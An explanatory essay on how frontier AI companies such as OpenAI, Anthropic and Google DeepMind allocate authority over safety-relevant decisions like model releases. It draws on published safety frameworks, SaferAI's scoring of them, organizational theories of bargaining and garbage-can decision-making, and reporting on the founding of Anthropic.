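# How frontier AI companies make strategic decisions that bear on safety

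## Which decisions matter for safety, and who has the right to make them?

Frontier AI companies train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models write software, carry out research tasks and answer questions for a very large number of people. All three companies accept that more capable models could also do severe harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or automate cyberattacks. Laws in California and the European Union now require large developers to describe how they manage such dangers, but the companies still decide what to train, what to release and which safeguards to apply.

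Tests may show that a model has a dangerous ability, but somebody must then decide what to do about it while also considering investors, customers, rivals, colleagues and the company's founding purpose. Outsiders can't easily tell how much that decision depends on the evidence and how much on the balance of power inside the company.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still oversees its commercial business. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees. It has an unusual outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect board members. Google DeepMind began as an independent London company that Google bought in 2014, and it now develops the Gemini models as one division of a much larger corporation. Meta, which owns Facebook, and xAI, founded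 by Elon Musk, also train frontier models and are included below for comparison.

### The kinds of decision

A decision is strategic and relevant to safety if a company's leaders make it, it would be hard to reverse, and it changes the risk from the company's models or the company's ability to reduce that risk. An engineer's choice of test questions rarely qualifies, but publishing a model's weights (the numerical parameters that define it) does, because anyone can then copy and run them and the company can't take them back.

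Release is the most visible kind of decision, and it includes internal deployment as well as public launches. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be used internally first, above all for AI research, and they judged in April 2025 that governance of this step appeared absent. The three companies' current rules cover at least part of it. For example, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal rollouts of certain highly capable models (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

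Limits on training come earlier in a model's life. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to halt further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" level of capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Decisions about computing power are less conspicuous, but they affect how much safety research a company can do, because the same chips can train the next model, serve paying customers or run safety experiments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that work on reducing risk sometimes demands sacrifices from other teams and can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

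Both of those documents are safety frameworks, a company's published rules linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Each company can amend its own framework, so keeping or changing a rule is also a strategic decision, particularly once the rule starts to delay a product.

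Choices about leadership and ownership determine who will make decisions about all of a company's models, and whose interests those people must serve. The last two kinds of decision that matter for safety concern government work and political advocacy. A government contract determines who uses a model and for what, while lobbying can change the rules for competitors as well. OpenAI, for instance, backed state bills in Florida and California on tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

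Public documents describe decision rights, meaning the formal authority to make, block or review a decision, for only some of these matters. The companies describe them most fully for releases. Their frameworks include little about computing power beyond a general duty to provide enough resources for safety, and they give no one a veto over lobbying. Anthropic goes a little further on contracts, requiring one named official to check major ones against its policy.

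### OpenAI

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests and puts the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The panel judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold in one of three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement) and may ask for deeper testing first. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model that reaches "High" also needs a Safeguards Report. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes others.

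"OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO or a person the CEO designates, makes the final decision, including the decision to accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and the company states that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs.

The group has some narrower powers. It decides whether doubtful cases fall under the framework, and it approves the threat models (accounts of how a capability could lead to harm) on which the thresholds are based. OpenAI has also committed to documenting the group's reasoning and letting employees request a summary, with limits for sensitive information. If a CEO overruled the group, colleagues would therefore probably know.

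The board is above the CEO. Its Safety and Security Committee receives "visibility into processes" and may review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework does not require the committee's consent before a release, so the committee has to notice a problem and act on it, possibly after the launch.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, places the committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. It also gives the directors of an Irish subsidiary oversight of systemic risk for European purposes. For the details of release decisions, it refers to the older document, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach.

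### Anthropic

At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. Internal experts first draft a Risk Report on the company's models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The CEO and the officer then make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment. Ordinarily, they send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after they have decided.

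A company may argue that its model adds little danger because other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, which is called marginal risk analysis. If this argument plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, the order changes, and the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. OpenAI also allows itself to relax safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protections, but it does not move that decision to its board. It must acknowledge the change publicly, not meaningfully increase overall risk and stay more protective than the rival.

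On paper, Anthropic's rule is a real veto, but it has limits. Someone must judge whether the argument played a "major role", and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose authority the veto would limit. The veto also applies to Risk Reports rather than to each launch, and these reports come out every three to six months and cover many models at once.

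The officer's position is similarly uncertain. Read literally, the policy requires both the CEO and the officer to approve a release, so the officer could block one alone. Anthropic does not state in the policy what happens if the two disagree, or who appoints and dismisses the officer. The Trust's position has become somewhat stronger. Since April 2026, it can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026, list of revisions).

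### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind bases its procedure on the safety case, a structured argument that a model's severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve the safety case for a model with critical capabilities before general release. This is formally stricter than OpenAI's arrangement because some governance body has to approve first.

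The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework named three councils that could be involved: the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The September 2025 version replaced these names with "appropriate governance function". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) marked this change down as a loss of transparency. An outsider cannot tell from the new wording who could stop a Gemini release, or whether those people are also responsible for Gemini's commercial success.

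### How the written procedures score

That comparison of versions was a small part of a much larger study, in which Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management organization SaferAI scored the frameworks of all twelve companies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria, derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave each company between 0% and 100% on each. One researcher first scored risk governance and another scored everything else, then two more checked the scores for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "may consider". The team based its scores only on the frameworks and left out other evidence, such as the reports that companies publish alongside their models.

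Overall scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median for risk governance, which covers decision rights, was 20%, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. Much of what the evaluators wanted already exists somewhere in the industry, but most companies have not adopted it.

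Among the decision-making criteria, companies scored highest on having rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50%, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each scored 75%, against 10% for xAI. The scores reflect how clear the rules are about who decides and on what grounds, not how much restraint they impose. OpenAI earned its 75% for a procedure that lets the CEO proceed without the advisers. Companies' scores differ more on the criteria for independent checks.

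| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance overall | 35% | 49% | 12% |
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Board-level risk committee | 90% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% | 10% |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| External audit | 50% | 75% | 10% |
| Public description of governance | 75% | 50% | 10% |

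OpenAI and Anthropic have nearly the same overall score but quite different designs. OpenAI relies on a committee of directors and a standing panel of advisers, while Anthropic relies on one officer and an outside trust. OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory panel, and Anthropic scored 10% on the same measure. Google DeepMind's low scores may reflect limited disclosure as much as weak controls, because a corporation of Google's size has compliance structures that its AI division need not describe in a safety framework.

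The evaluators acknowledge that companies don't always do what their documents say, citing xAI, which released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety documentation although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. The totals are also low partly because the standard of comparison is older industries, which had decades of accidents to learn from. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, so that ranking should be treated with some caution. The governance scores for the three main companies rest on quotations that anyone can check, but they are better evidence of what each company has put in writing than of how safe it is.

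Parts of that map are out of date. The team scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026 and had amended four more times by July. The scores therefore predate the current rules on when the board and the Trust must give approval. Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, with earlier warning levels for some risks and a higher security standard for others, according to an outside summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. OpenAI's scores are the most current because its 2025 release procedure still applies.

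Some of these documents now have legal force. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation but note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI has designated its 2026 governance document as its framework under this law, and in it promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The company judges what is acceptable, so a CEO who disagreed with the Safety Advisory Group about a model's risk and deployed it would not obviously have broken the promise.

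Formal rights only partly explain what a company does. A board with the power to reverse a release may lack the information to do so in time, or its members may lack the staff and investor support to keep their seats afterward. Advisers without a veto may still win most of their arguments if the CEO would rather delay a launch by a week than overrule them on the record. Explaining an actual decision therefore requires knowing whose support the decision-maker needed and what those people wanted in return.

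## How does a company with conflicting goals reach a decision?

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), the economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March argued that individuals have goals but "collectivities of people do not". They rejected economists' long-standing description of a firm as if it were one person who wanted the highest possible profit and knew everything needed to earn it. A company like that would consider a worrying safety test alongside costs and sales when calculating how to maximize profit. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes that line about collectivities and calls the book probably the most important single contribution to the study of how firms work internally.

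### The coalition and what it costs

Cyert and March treated a firm as a coalition of managers, employees, investors, customers and others who want different things. Each member stays only while the firm offers enough in return. A leader needs a dominant coalition, a group whose combined support is enough to set the company's course, but doesn't have to satisfy everyone equally.

Leaders hold a coalition together with side payments, which can be money, personal treatment, authority or company policy. Cyert and March thought policy commitments were especially important. In Gibbons's example, a business school dean wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favor strategy over finance. An AI company might similarly keep its researchers by promising to publish their work or reserve computing power for them. OpenAI promised computing power to its Superalignment safety team in 2023. Such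 promises change what the organization does, so its goals result from the bargaining instead of existing beforehand. Gibbons argues that leaders rely on policy promises because internal decisions are hard to write into a contract. This also makes the promises hard to enforce once the leader's needs change.

Bargaining also affects how people treat evidence. Cyert and March expected employees to slant the information they passed upward in order to influence decisions, and their superiors to discount it accordingly. If so, a CEO may discount a warning from safety staff because they usually favor caution. The same warning from the head of sales would carry more weight. The influence of a technical argument then depends partly on who makes it, which makes it harder to separate the effects of arguments from those of coalitions.

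### How firms live with disagreement

Members of a coalition can work together for years without settling their differences. Cyert and March called this the quasi-resolution of conflict. The firm handles conflicting goals by separating them or pursuing them in turn. One department looks after sales and another after quality, and each needs only to reach a level that the others accept. Similarly, people who disagree deeply about the dangers of AI may still agree on a test threshold in a safety framework, and their disagreement doesn't become open conflict until a model comes close to the threshold.

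Firms also attend to goals one at a time. A company might focus on growth until an accident occurs, then on safety until sales fall, and never weigh the two together. Separating the goals this way gets harder when both depend on the same choice, such as a release date.

Cyert and March also described uncertainty avoidance. Managers prefer reacting to recent results over forecasting distant events, and they use contracts, standard procedures and industry customs to make their surroundings more predictable. This works well for problems that produce frequent small failures, such as faulty deliveries, but badly for catastrophic risk, because a company may receive no feedback until the harm is very large.

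Managers start looking for solutions when a problem arises, and they look close to it first. Cyert and March called this problemistic search. If a test showed that a model could help someone make a weapon, the company would probably try a better filter on the model's answers before reconsidering its whole release schedule. Managers stop searching once they find a solution that is good enough.

Cyert and March's account of search led them to expect more innovation from struggling firms than from successful ones. The evidence available to them did not support this, as Pitelis (2007) recounts in *A Note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)*. They explained the mismatch by organizational slack, meaning resources beyond what is needed to keep every member in the coalition. Success creates slack, which funds projects that a group inside the firm strongly supports but that managers would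 refuse if money were short. Long-term safety research can be such a project, particularly when no product depends on it. But Pitelis points out that managers can also spend slack on other discretionary projects or on calming internal conflict.

### When a rival speeds up

A company needs some standard for deciding whether its results are good enough. Cyert and March called this standard the aspiration level and proposed a simple rule for it, which Luo and Shinkle (2024), in *Environmental Context and Organizational Aspiration Determination*, write as follows:

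Aₜ = a₁Aₜ₋₁ + a₂Pₜ₋₁ + a₃Cₜ₋₁

Here A is the target, P is the company's own performance and C is the performance of comparable companies. The subscript t marks the current period and t−1 the one before. The weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ each lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so the new target is a weighted average of the old target, the company's recent performance and the recent performance of comparable companies.

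Suppose a hypothetical AI company measures its success in major releases per year. It sets each year's target by adding the previous year's target, weighted 0.3, its own releases that year, weighted 0.3, and its main rival's releases, weighted 0.4. In the first year it plans four releases and makes four, but the rival makes eight. The target for the second year is therefore 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6.

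Suppose the company has 100 units of computing power a year. Serving existing customers takes 25 units and each release takes 12. In the first year this leaves 27 units of slack, and 20 of them go to long-term safety research. In the second year the company makes only five releases while the rival makes eight again, and these results determine the third year's target.

| Hypothetical company | Target (releases) | Computing power for releases | Slack |
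|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 4.0 | 48.0 | 27.0 |
| Year 2 | 5.6 | 67.2 | 7.8 |
| Year 3 | 6.4 | 76.6 | −1.6 |

By the second year the slack no longer covers the safety research, and by the third year no slack is left, although nobody has argued that the research is worthless. The target rises even in the third year, when the rival has not sped up any further, because the average is still adjusting to the earlier increase.

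The result depends heavily on the weights. If the company gave its rival a weight of only 0.1 and split the rest equally, its second-year target would be 4.4 releases, and it would have 22.2 units of slack, enough to keep the research going. A large new investment could also restore the slack, and AI companies have raised a great deal of money. The research would be even better protected if important employees would leave without it. Its 20 units would then be part of what the company had to spend to keep the coalition together, and the product teams would have to bargain for them.

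Luo and Shinkle tested how companies weigh their own recent performance, their rivals' performance and their old targets, using the sales targets on which US public companies based executive pay between 2006 and 2016. In industries that changed unpredictably, companies put more weight on their own recent performance and their rivals', and less on their old targets. Rivals' performance also counted for more in industries with plentiful opportunities for growth, but for less in more complex industries. AI is growing quickly and changes unpredictably, but it is also complex, so the findings suggest conflicting answers about how much weight AI companies put on their rivals' performance.

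Giving less weight to old targets may matter most for companies that began with a mission. Luo and Shinkle treat an old target as reflecting an organization's past experience as well as its mission and vision. A company in a fast-changing industry may therefore measure itself less against its founding purpose, even if no one proposes abandoning it. Their study looked at sales, though, and frontier AI companies rarely publish the internal targets needed for a similar test.

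### Politics in fast-moving companies

Cyert and March thought that conflicting goals made a firm political. *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt and Bourgeois, 1988) examined politics among the top executives of eight private microcomputer companies near San Francisco in 1984 and 1985, when the industry was changing fast. The researchers interviewed all 52 members of the top teams at these companies, which had between 50 and 500 employees. They traced one major decision per company, such as whether to form an alliance or build a machine compatible with IBM's. They also used questionnaires to measure how much influence executives had, how often they disagreed and how often they formed alliances with one another.

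Eisenhardt and Bourgeois defined politics as indirect and often covert action, such as withholding information, controlling the agenda or lobbying before a meeting. They did not count open argument. The four politically active companies had the most dominant chief executives. Colleagues rated the influence of those chief executives between 9.1 and 9.6 out of 10, at least 2.3 points above any other executive. In the four less political companies, the chief executives' ratings ranged from 7.5 to 8.9, at most 1.3 points above the next-highest-rated executive.

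Executives could disagree without engaging in politics. Zap, one of the companies in the study, had the most conflict overall, but its executives argued in meetings and then accepted the president's decision, even when they had opposed it. At another company, First, the vice presidents held what they called "outlaw staff meetings" without the chairman. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois concluded that a dominant chief executive turned shared problems into a competition for that person's attention.

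They also found that executives in the political companies turned repeatedly to the same one or two allies, whereas the usual view is that people join forces issue by issue. These allies tended to be of similar age, have neighboring offices or share a history. When First's chairman decided to rename the company, the heads of finance and marketing both fought the decision, but neither knew the other's view and they never worked together. In most of the less political companies, similar ages and neighboring offices did not produce stable alliances.

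The political companies performed worse. Two of them failed, while Zap and another open-debate company, Forefront, grew strongly and sold shares to the public. Politics took up executives' time and kept information from people who needed it. But poor results can also lead a board to bring in a dominant boss, as happened at one of the failed companies. A sample of eight companies is too small to separate these effects. The division into two groups also rests more on the interviews than on the questionnaires, where the lowest-scoring political company got 4.5 on the 10-point alliance scale and the highest-scoring of the others got 4.4.

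The study is a reason for AI companies not to treat loud arguments about safety as a sign of failure, because silence under a powerful CEO may be worse. Gibbons describes a later economic model by Powell (2015) with a similar logic, in which concentrated control makes lobbying more rewarding and organizations add bureaucratic rules to limit it. Fixed test thresholds could limit lobbying over safety decisions, although less effectively when the CEO can decide without the advisory panel, as at OpenAI. The computer companies' success was commercial, however, so open debate may have helped them sell machines without making them better at avoiding harm to outsiders.

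### The split that produced Anthropic

At the end of 2020, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left the company with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues. Together they founded Anthropic. The reasons both companies have given for the split have changed over time.

OpenAI (2020) announced the departure on December 29 in friendly terms. Sam Altman, its CEO, said he hoped for a collaborative relationship, and Amodei told colleagues that everyone shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Farewell statements are poor evidence of what people thought, but OpenAI did describe a difference in direction, writing that the new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". OpenAI had launched its first commercial product a few months earlier, and in the same announcement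 it put research, product and partnerships under one executive, Mira Murati.

Amodei was blunter in a Bloomberg interview in June 2026, asking why anyone would argue with people when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (Business Today, 2026). The difference in vision suggests a lost argument about what OpenAI should be, while the lack of trust suggests that one side no longer expected the other to keep a bargain.

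The fullest account is a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by To Vima. They interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders. By then the companies were competing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic was presenting itself as a "healthy alternative" to its rivals, so people on both sides had reasons to tell the story in their own favor. Some details are still specific enough to compare with Cyert and March's theory.

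In early 2018, after Elon Musk left OpenAI, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, would not be in charge. Altman agreed. Amodei later learned that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever that they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job. Amodei felt that the two promises conflicted. In Cyert and March's terms, Altman had offered authority in exchange for support.

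The leaders then tried keeping people apart. Brockman wanted to join the project developing GPT, the language models that would later power ChatGPT, but Dario Amodei wanted to keep him off it. Daniela Amodei, who was leading the project with the researcher Alec Radford, offered to step down rather than let him join. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way, which kept Brockman off the project but left the quarrel unresolved.

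A clearer bargain followed in November 2019. Amodei became vice president of research, reporting directly to Altman, with the same public relations treatment as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, according to Altman's email to the board, Amodei agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on". The bargain secured his tolerance of other people's projects without resolving the disagreement about which projects were worthwhile.

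The truce lasted a few months. Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, which they denied. In 2020 Brockman wrote a review accusing Daniela Amodei of creating bureaucratic processes to get her way, and she rebutted it point by point. When Altman later asked Dario Amodei to stay, Amodei said he would do so only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. To keep him, Altman would have had to give up his own authority over research and push aside Brockman, another member of the coalition.

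Amodei and Brockman also disagreed on substance. In 2017, OpenAI's leaders briefly considered Brockman's idea of selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting. During his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which study and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He proposed 75% public good and 25% market. Brockman also came to believe that OpenAI and Anthropic had different philosophies, but he traced the difference to a 2016 conversation in which he wanted to tell the whole American public what was coming and Amodei preferred to tell the government first.

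The evidence fits a failed bargain better than a single lost argument about safety. Most of the reported fights were about authority, credit and who worked with whom. Hagey and Jin do not describe any case where Amodei's group presented a safety finding, asked OpenAI to delay a model and was refused. OpenAI seems to have dropped the idea of selling AGI to governments, so Amodei did not lose that argument either. He wrote the memo after refusing to stay on Altman's terms, so it may have explained a decision he had already made.

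The disagreement about purpose helps explain what the group did next. People who only wanted better jobs or more credit could have gone to Google. Amodei's demand to report to the board fits both explanations. It would have given him more power, but someone who believed that safety decisions should not depend on a CEO he distrusted might also have asked for it. The split was probably both a failed bargain and a dispute about direction that distrust made impossible to manage.

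Eisenhardt and Bourgeois's findings fit the episode only in part. Amodei's allies included his sister and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, who was on OpenAI's board, and all three had lived in the same house. Their closeness resembles the stable alliances at the computer companies. But they also shared a commitment to AI safety, so nobody can tell how much of their alliance came from friendship and how much from conviction. The trouble also did not begin under an all-powerful chief executive, since Altman was filling a gap that Musk had left and making promises partly because he needed support.

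### Where the theory runs short

Almost any outcome can be described as a bargain after the fact. Cyert and March's readers can explain Amodei's departure by saying that OpenAI had not offered him enough, but if he had stayed, they could have said that it had. The explanation means little unless someone can measure in advance how much would be enough. Pitelis acknowledges that concepts such as internal conflict and spare resources are hard to measure.

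Cyert and March also don't explain where the members' power comes from or how it changes. *Bringing Politics Back In* (Levinthal and Pham, 2024) addresses this with a computer model of a company whose divisions gain power by contributing to its profits. The divisions in control choose a strategy that favors them, which raises their profits and increases their power. Other divisions adapt to the strategy and may come to support it, even if it isn't in their long-term interest.

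Levinthal and Pham compared this self-interested politics with decisions by a leader with limited foresight who sought what was best for the whole company. When the divisions' goals conflicted mildly or moderately, politics helped the company adapt, because a small shift in power could bring in a new coalition with a new strategy. When goals conflicted sharply, the old coalition stayed in power and the company adapted less well.

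These assumptions are too simple for an AI company, because they imply that a safety team that earned no revenue would have no power. Skilled researchers are scarce and can leave, and outsiders gain influence by supplying money and computing power. Amodei's group had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, which gave its members value inside OpenAI and the means to start a competitor. The entrenchment that Levinthal and Pham describe is still plausible for safety staff who stay, since those who spend years preparing evidence for product launches may come to see the launch schedule as fixed.

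Cyert and March explain why people slant evidence and why listeners discount it, but not when a test result will be strong enough to persuade someone who would rather ignore it. They also say little about timing. The same warning may stop a release in a quiet month but fail to stop one a week before a rival's launch, even if the same people are involved and want the same things. March later helped develop the garbage can model, in which a decision depends on which problems, solutions and people are present when a choice comes up.

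## When does timing decide more than argument?

Bargaining only works if people know what they want and are present to ask for it. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) used the term "organized anarchies" for organizations that can count on neither. They had universities mainly in mind but thought that almost any organization works this way part of the time.

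An organized anarchy has three features. Its preferences are problematic, meaning its goals are vague or inconsistent and members often discover what they want by acting. Its technology is unclear, meaning members don't understand how their methods produce results and rely on trial and error. Its participation is fluid, meaning the time people give to a decision depends on what else they have to do.

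A frontier AI company has all three features to some degree. OpenAI's leaders disagreed about how commercial the company should be, developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and executives divide their time among many projects. But unlike most universities, a frontier AI company has a chief executive who can simply give an order.

Cohen and colleagues thought of a decision as the meeting of four fairly independent streams: problems, solutions, participants and choice opportunities. A choice opportunity is an occasion when people expect the organization to decide something, such as whom to hire or how to spend a budget. Solutions often exist before the problems they are used for. The paper's example was the computer, which people promoted before anyone had settled what problem it would solve. Participants drop their problems and favorite solutions into whichever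 choice is open, as if into a garbage can, so people meeting to set a release date may end up arguing about status, pay or strategy.

Organizations then decide in one of three ways. An AI company decides by resolution if its engineers fix a model's dangerous behavior and the company then decides whether to release the model. It decides by oversight if it makes that decision quickly, while the people who might have raised concerns about the danger are busy elsewhere. It decides by flight if those concerns delay the decision until the people who hold them take them to another forum, such as the planning of the next model. The company can then decide on the release, but it hasn't solved the problem.

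### Inside the simulation

Cohen and colleagues turned these ideas into a computer program. Their simulated organization had ten decision-makers, ten choices and twenty problems, and each run lasted twenty periods. One choice and two problems entered in each of the first ten periods.

Together, the decision-makers had 5.5 units of energy (time and effort) per period. The program multiplied this by a "solution coefficient" of 0.6, which represented the quality of the available solutions. That left 3.3 useful units per period and 66 over the whole run. Each problem took 1.1 units to solve under a light load, 2.2 under a moderate load and 3.3 under a heavy one. Even under the heavy load, the organization had just enough energy in principle to solve all twenty problems.

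The organization makes a choice as soon as

0.6 × E ≥ R

where E is all the energy that participants have spent on the choice so far, and R is the total requirement of the problems attached to it now. Energy accumulates, but the requirement falls whenever a problem leaves, so a choice can become easy without anyone solving anything. In each period, every participant and every problem goes to the available choice that seems closest to completion.

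The program also limited which problems could reach which choices. With unsegmented access, any problem could reach any choice. With hierarchical access, important problems could reach many choices, and the most important choices were open only to important problems. With specialized access, each problem could reach just one choice. The same three patterns determined which people could take part in which choices. Cohen and colleagues combined the three patterns for problems and the three for people with the three loads and three ways of distributing energy among participants, which gave 81 kinds of organization. They ran each with four orders of arrival, for a total of 324 runs.

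A hypothetical example shows how the published program works. Three executives at an AI company each have 0.55 units of energy, which the coefficient reduces to 0.33. Three problems need 1.1 units each: the company's new chatbot gives false answers, it could help criminals, and the company has too few chips to run it. Any executive can attend any decision and raise any problem there.

| Period | Chatbot launch | Annual budget | Office lease |
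|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs 3.3, has 0.99 | Not open | Not open |
| 2 | Needs 0, has 0.99: decided by flight | Needs 3.3, has 0.99 | Not open |
| 3 | Closed | Needs 3.3, has 1.98 | Not open |
| 4 | Closed | Needs 3.3, has 2.97 | Not open |
| 5 | Closed | Needs 3.3, has 3.96: decided by resolution | Needs 0, has 0: decided by oversight |

After the first period the launch is 2.31 units short. The budget then opens, and the program gives every new choice a provisional requirement of 1.1 units. A problem that moved to the budget would add its own 1.1, for a total of 2.2, which is slightly less than 2.31, so all three problems move. Each executive subtracts a personal contribution of 0.33 from the provisional 1.1, gets 0.77, and moves too. With no problems left at the launch, the 0.99 units already spent are enough to decide it. In the fifth period everyone stays with the budget because it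 is nearly finished, and the lease goes through without anyone looking at it.

If the budget had opened one period later, the three problems would have stayed with the launch, and the executives would have solved them all before deciding whether to launch. The people and the evidence would have been the same. But the model records only that the company has decided, not whether it chose to launch, so it can't show on its own that bad timing leads to riskier releases.

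Across all runs, organizations made nine of their ten choices on average but left 12.3 of their twenty problems unsolved. Only 40% of the choices made resolved any problems, with 55% doing so under a light load, 30% under a moderate load and 36% under a heavy one. Important choices resolved problems less often than minor ones. In runs with some hierarchy, organizations made 86% of the early-arriving important choices by flight or oversight, compared with 54% of the less important ones. People and problems also tended to follow each other from choice to choice, so participants would feel they were always discussing the same things without result.

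Cohen and colleagues also used the model to predict what would happen to a large, rich university that lost its organizational slack. In the model, the share of its decisions that resolved problems fell from 68% to 21% at first, then recovered to 65% as adversity continued. These figures come from assumptions about universities rather than observations, but they suggest that a shortage of slack could also hurt safety work at an AI company by leaving people less time to deal with a problem before the next decision comes up, in addition to cutting research budgets.

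In the simulation, decisions resolved problems 26% of the time when problems could move freely between decisions (unsegmented access) and 58% when each problem was tied to one decision (specialized access). A safety framework that ties a test for biological weapons to the release decision works somewhat like specialized access, because the company can't settle the release by moving that danger to another meeting. But when access was restricted, problems also waited longer before anyone considered them. Similarly, if a framework doesn't list a danger, there may be no decision at which anyone is required to raise it.

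### Does the program match the theory?

In the example, the company decided on its launch after everyone had left the discussion. In *Recycling the Garbage Can*, Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001) reran the original program and found that its simulated people and problems moved in lockstep. They concluded that the simulation and the verbal theory were incompatible.

Fioretti and Lomi (2008) explain the objection in more detail in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*. The verbal theory describes chance meetings among independent streams, but in the program people and problems use almost the same rule to pick a choice, so they move as a block. When the problems leave a choice, they all leave together, and a decision follows even if nobody is there to make it. In the verbal theory, some problems might stay behind and keep blocking the decision. The program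 also has no separate stream of solutions, only the coefficient of 0.6.

In *Garbage Cans, New Institutionalism, and the Study of Politics*, Olsen (2002) rejected the critics' plan for rescuing garbage can theory as alien to the spirit of the original work. According to Fioretti and Lomi, he also defended the block movement because it conveyed how members of an organization keep meeting the same problems without solving them. Fioretti and Lomi thought the programmers should have let this behavior emerge from the model instead of building it in.

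They therefore wrote a new version in which people, problems, solutions and choices move separately and at random. It confirmed five of the eight original results, including that most decisions solve no problem and that important choices are the least likely to solve one. It did not confirm that organizations solve important problems first. The main result follows partly from arithmetic, because a person, a choice and a solution will meet by chance more often than those three and a problem will. Unlike the people in the model, safety staff who know the date of a launch meeting don't move at random and can make sure they attend.

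In *Garbage Can in the Lab*, Knudsen, Warglien and Yi (2012) tested whether people follow the original rule. Groups of four faced eight choices and sixteen problems over ten periods. Glynn, Greve and Rao report in *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making* that participants went to the choice closest to completion 57% of the time and to the one furthest from it 34% of the time. Moving at random solved more problems than either the participants' choices or the original rule. People evidently behave less uniformly than the 1972 program assumed, at least in a game where they have no conflicting interests.

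Glynn and colleagues rebuilt the model as a queue, like the line at a bank. Problems arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each employee can solve them at an average rate μ. The load is ρ = λ/μ. With a single employee, the average number of problems waiting is

ρ² / (1 − ρ)

A modest increase in work can produce a very large backlog. An employee who is busy half the time has an average of 0.5 problems waiting, while one who is busy 90% of the time has 8.1. An organization can shorten the queue by dropping problems that have waited too long. This makes the organization faster and more predictable but leaves more problems unsolved. Glynn and colleagues add that investors, the media or social movements can keep a problem from being forgotten.

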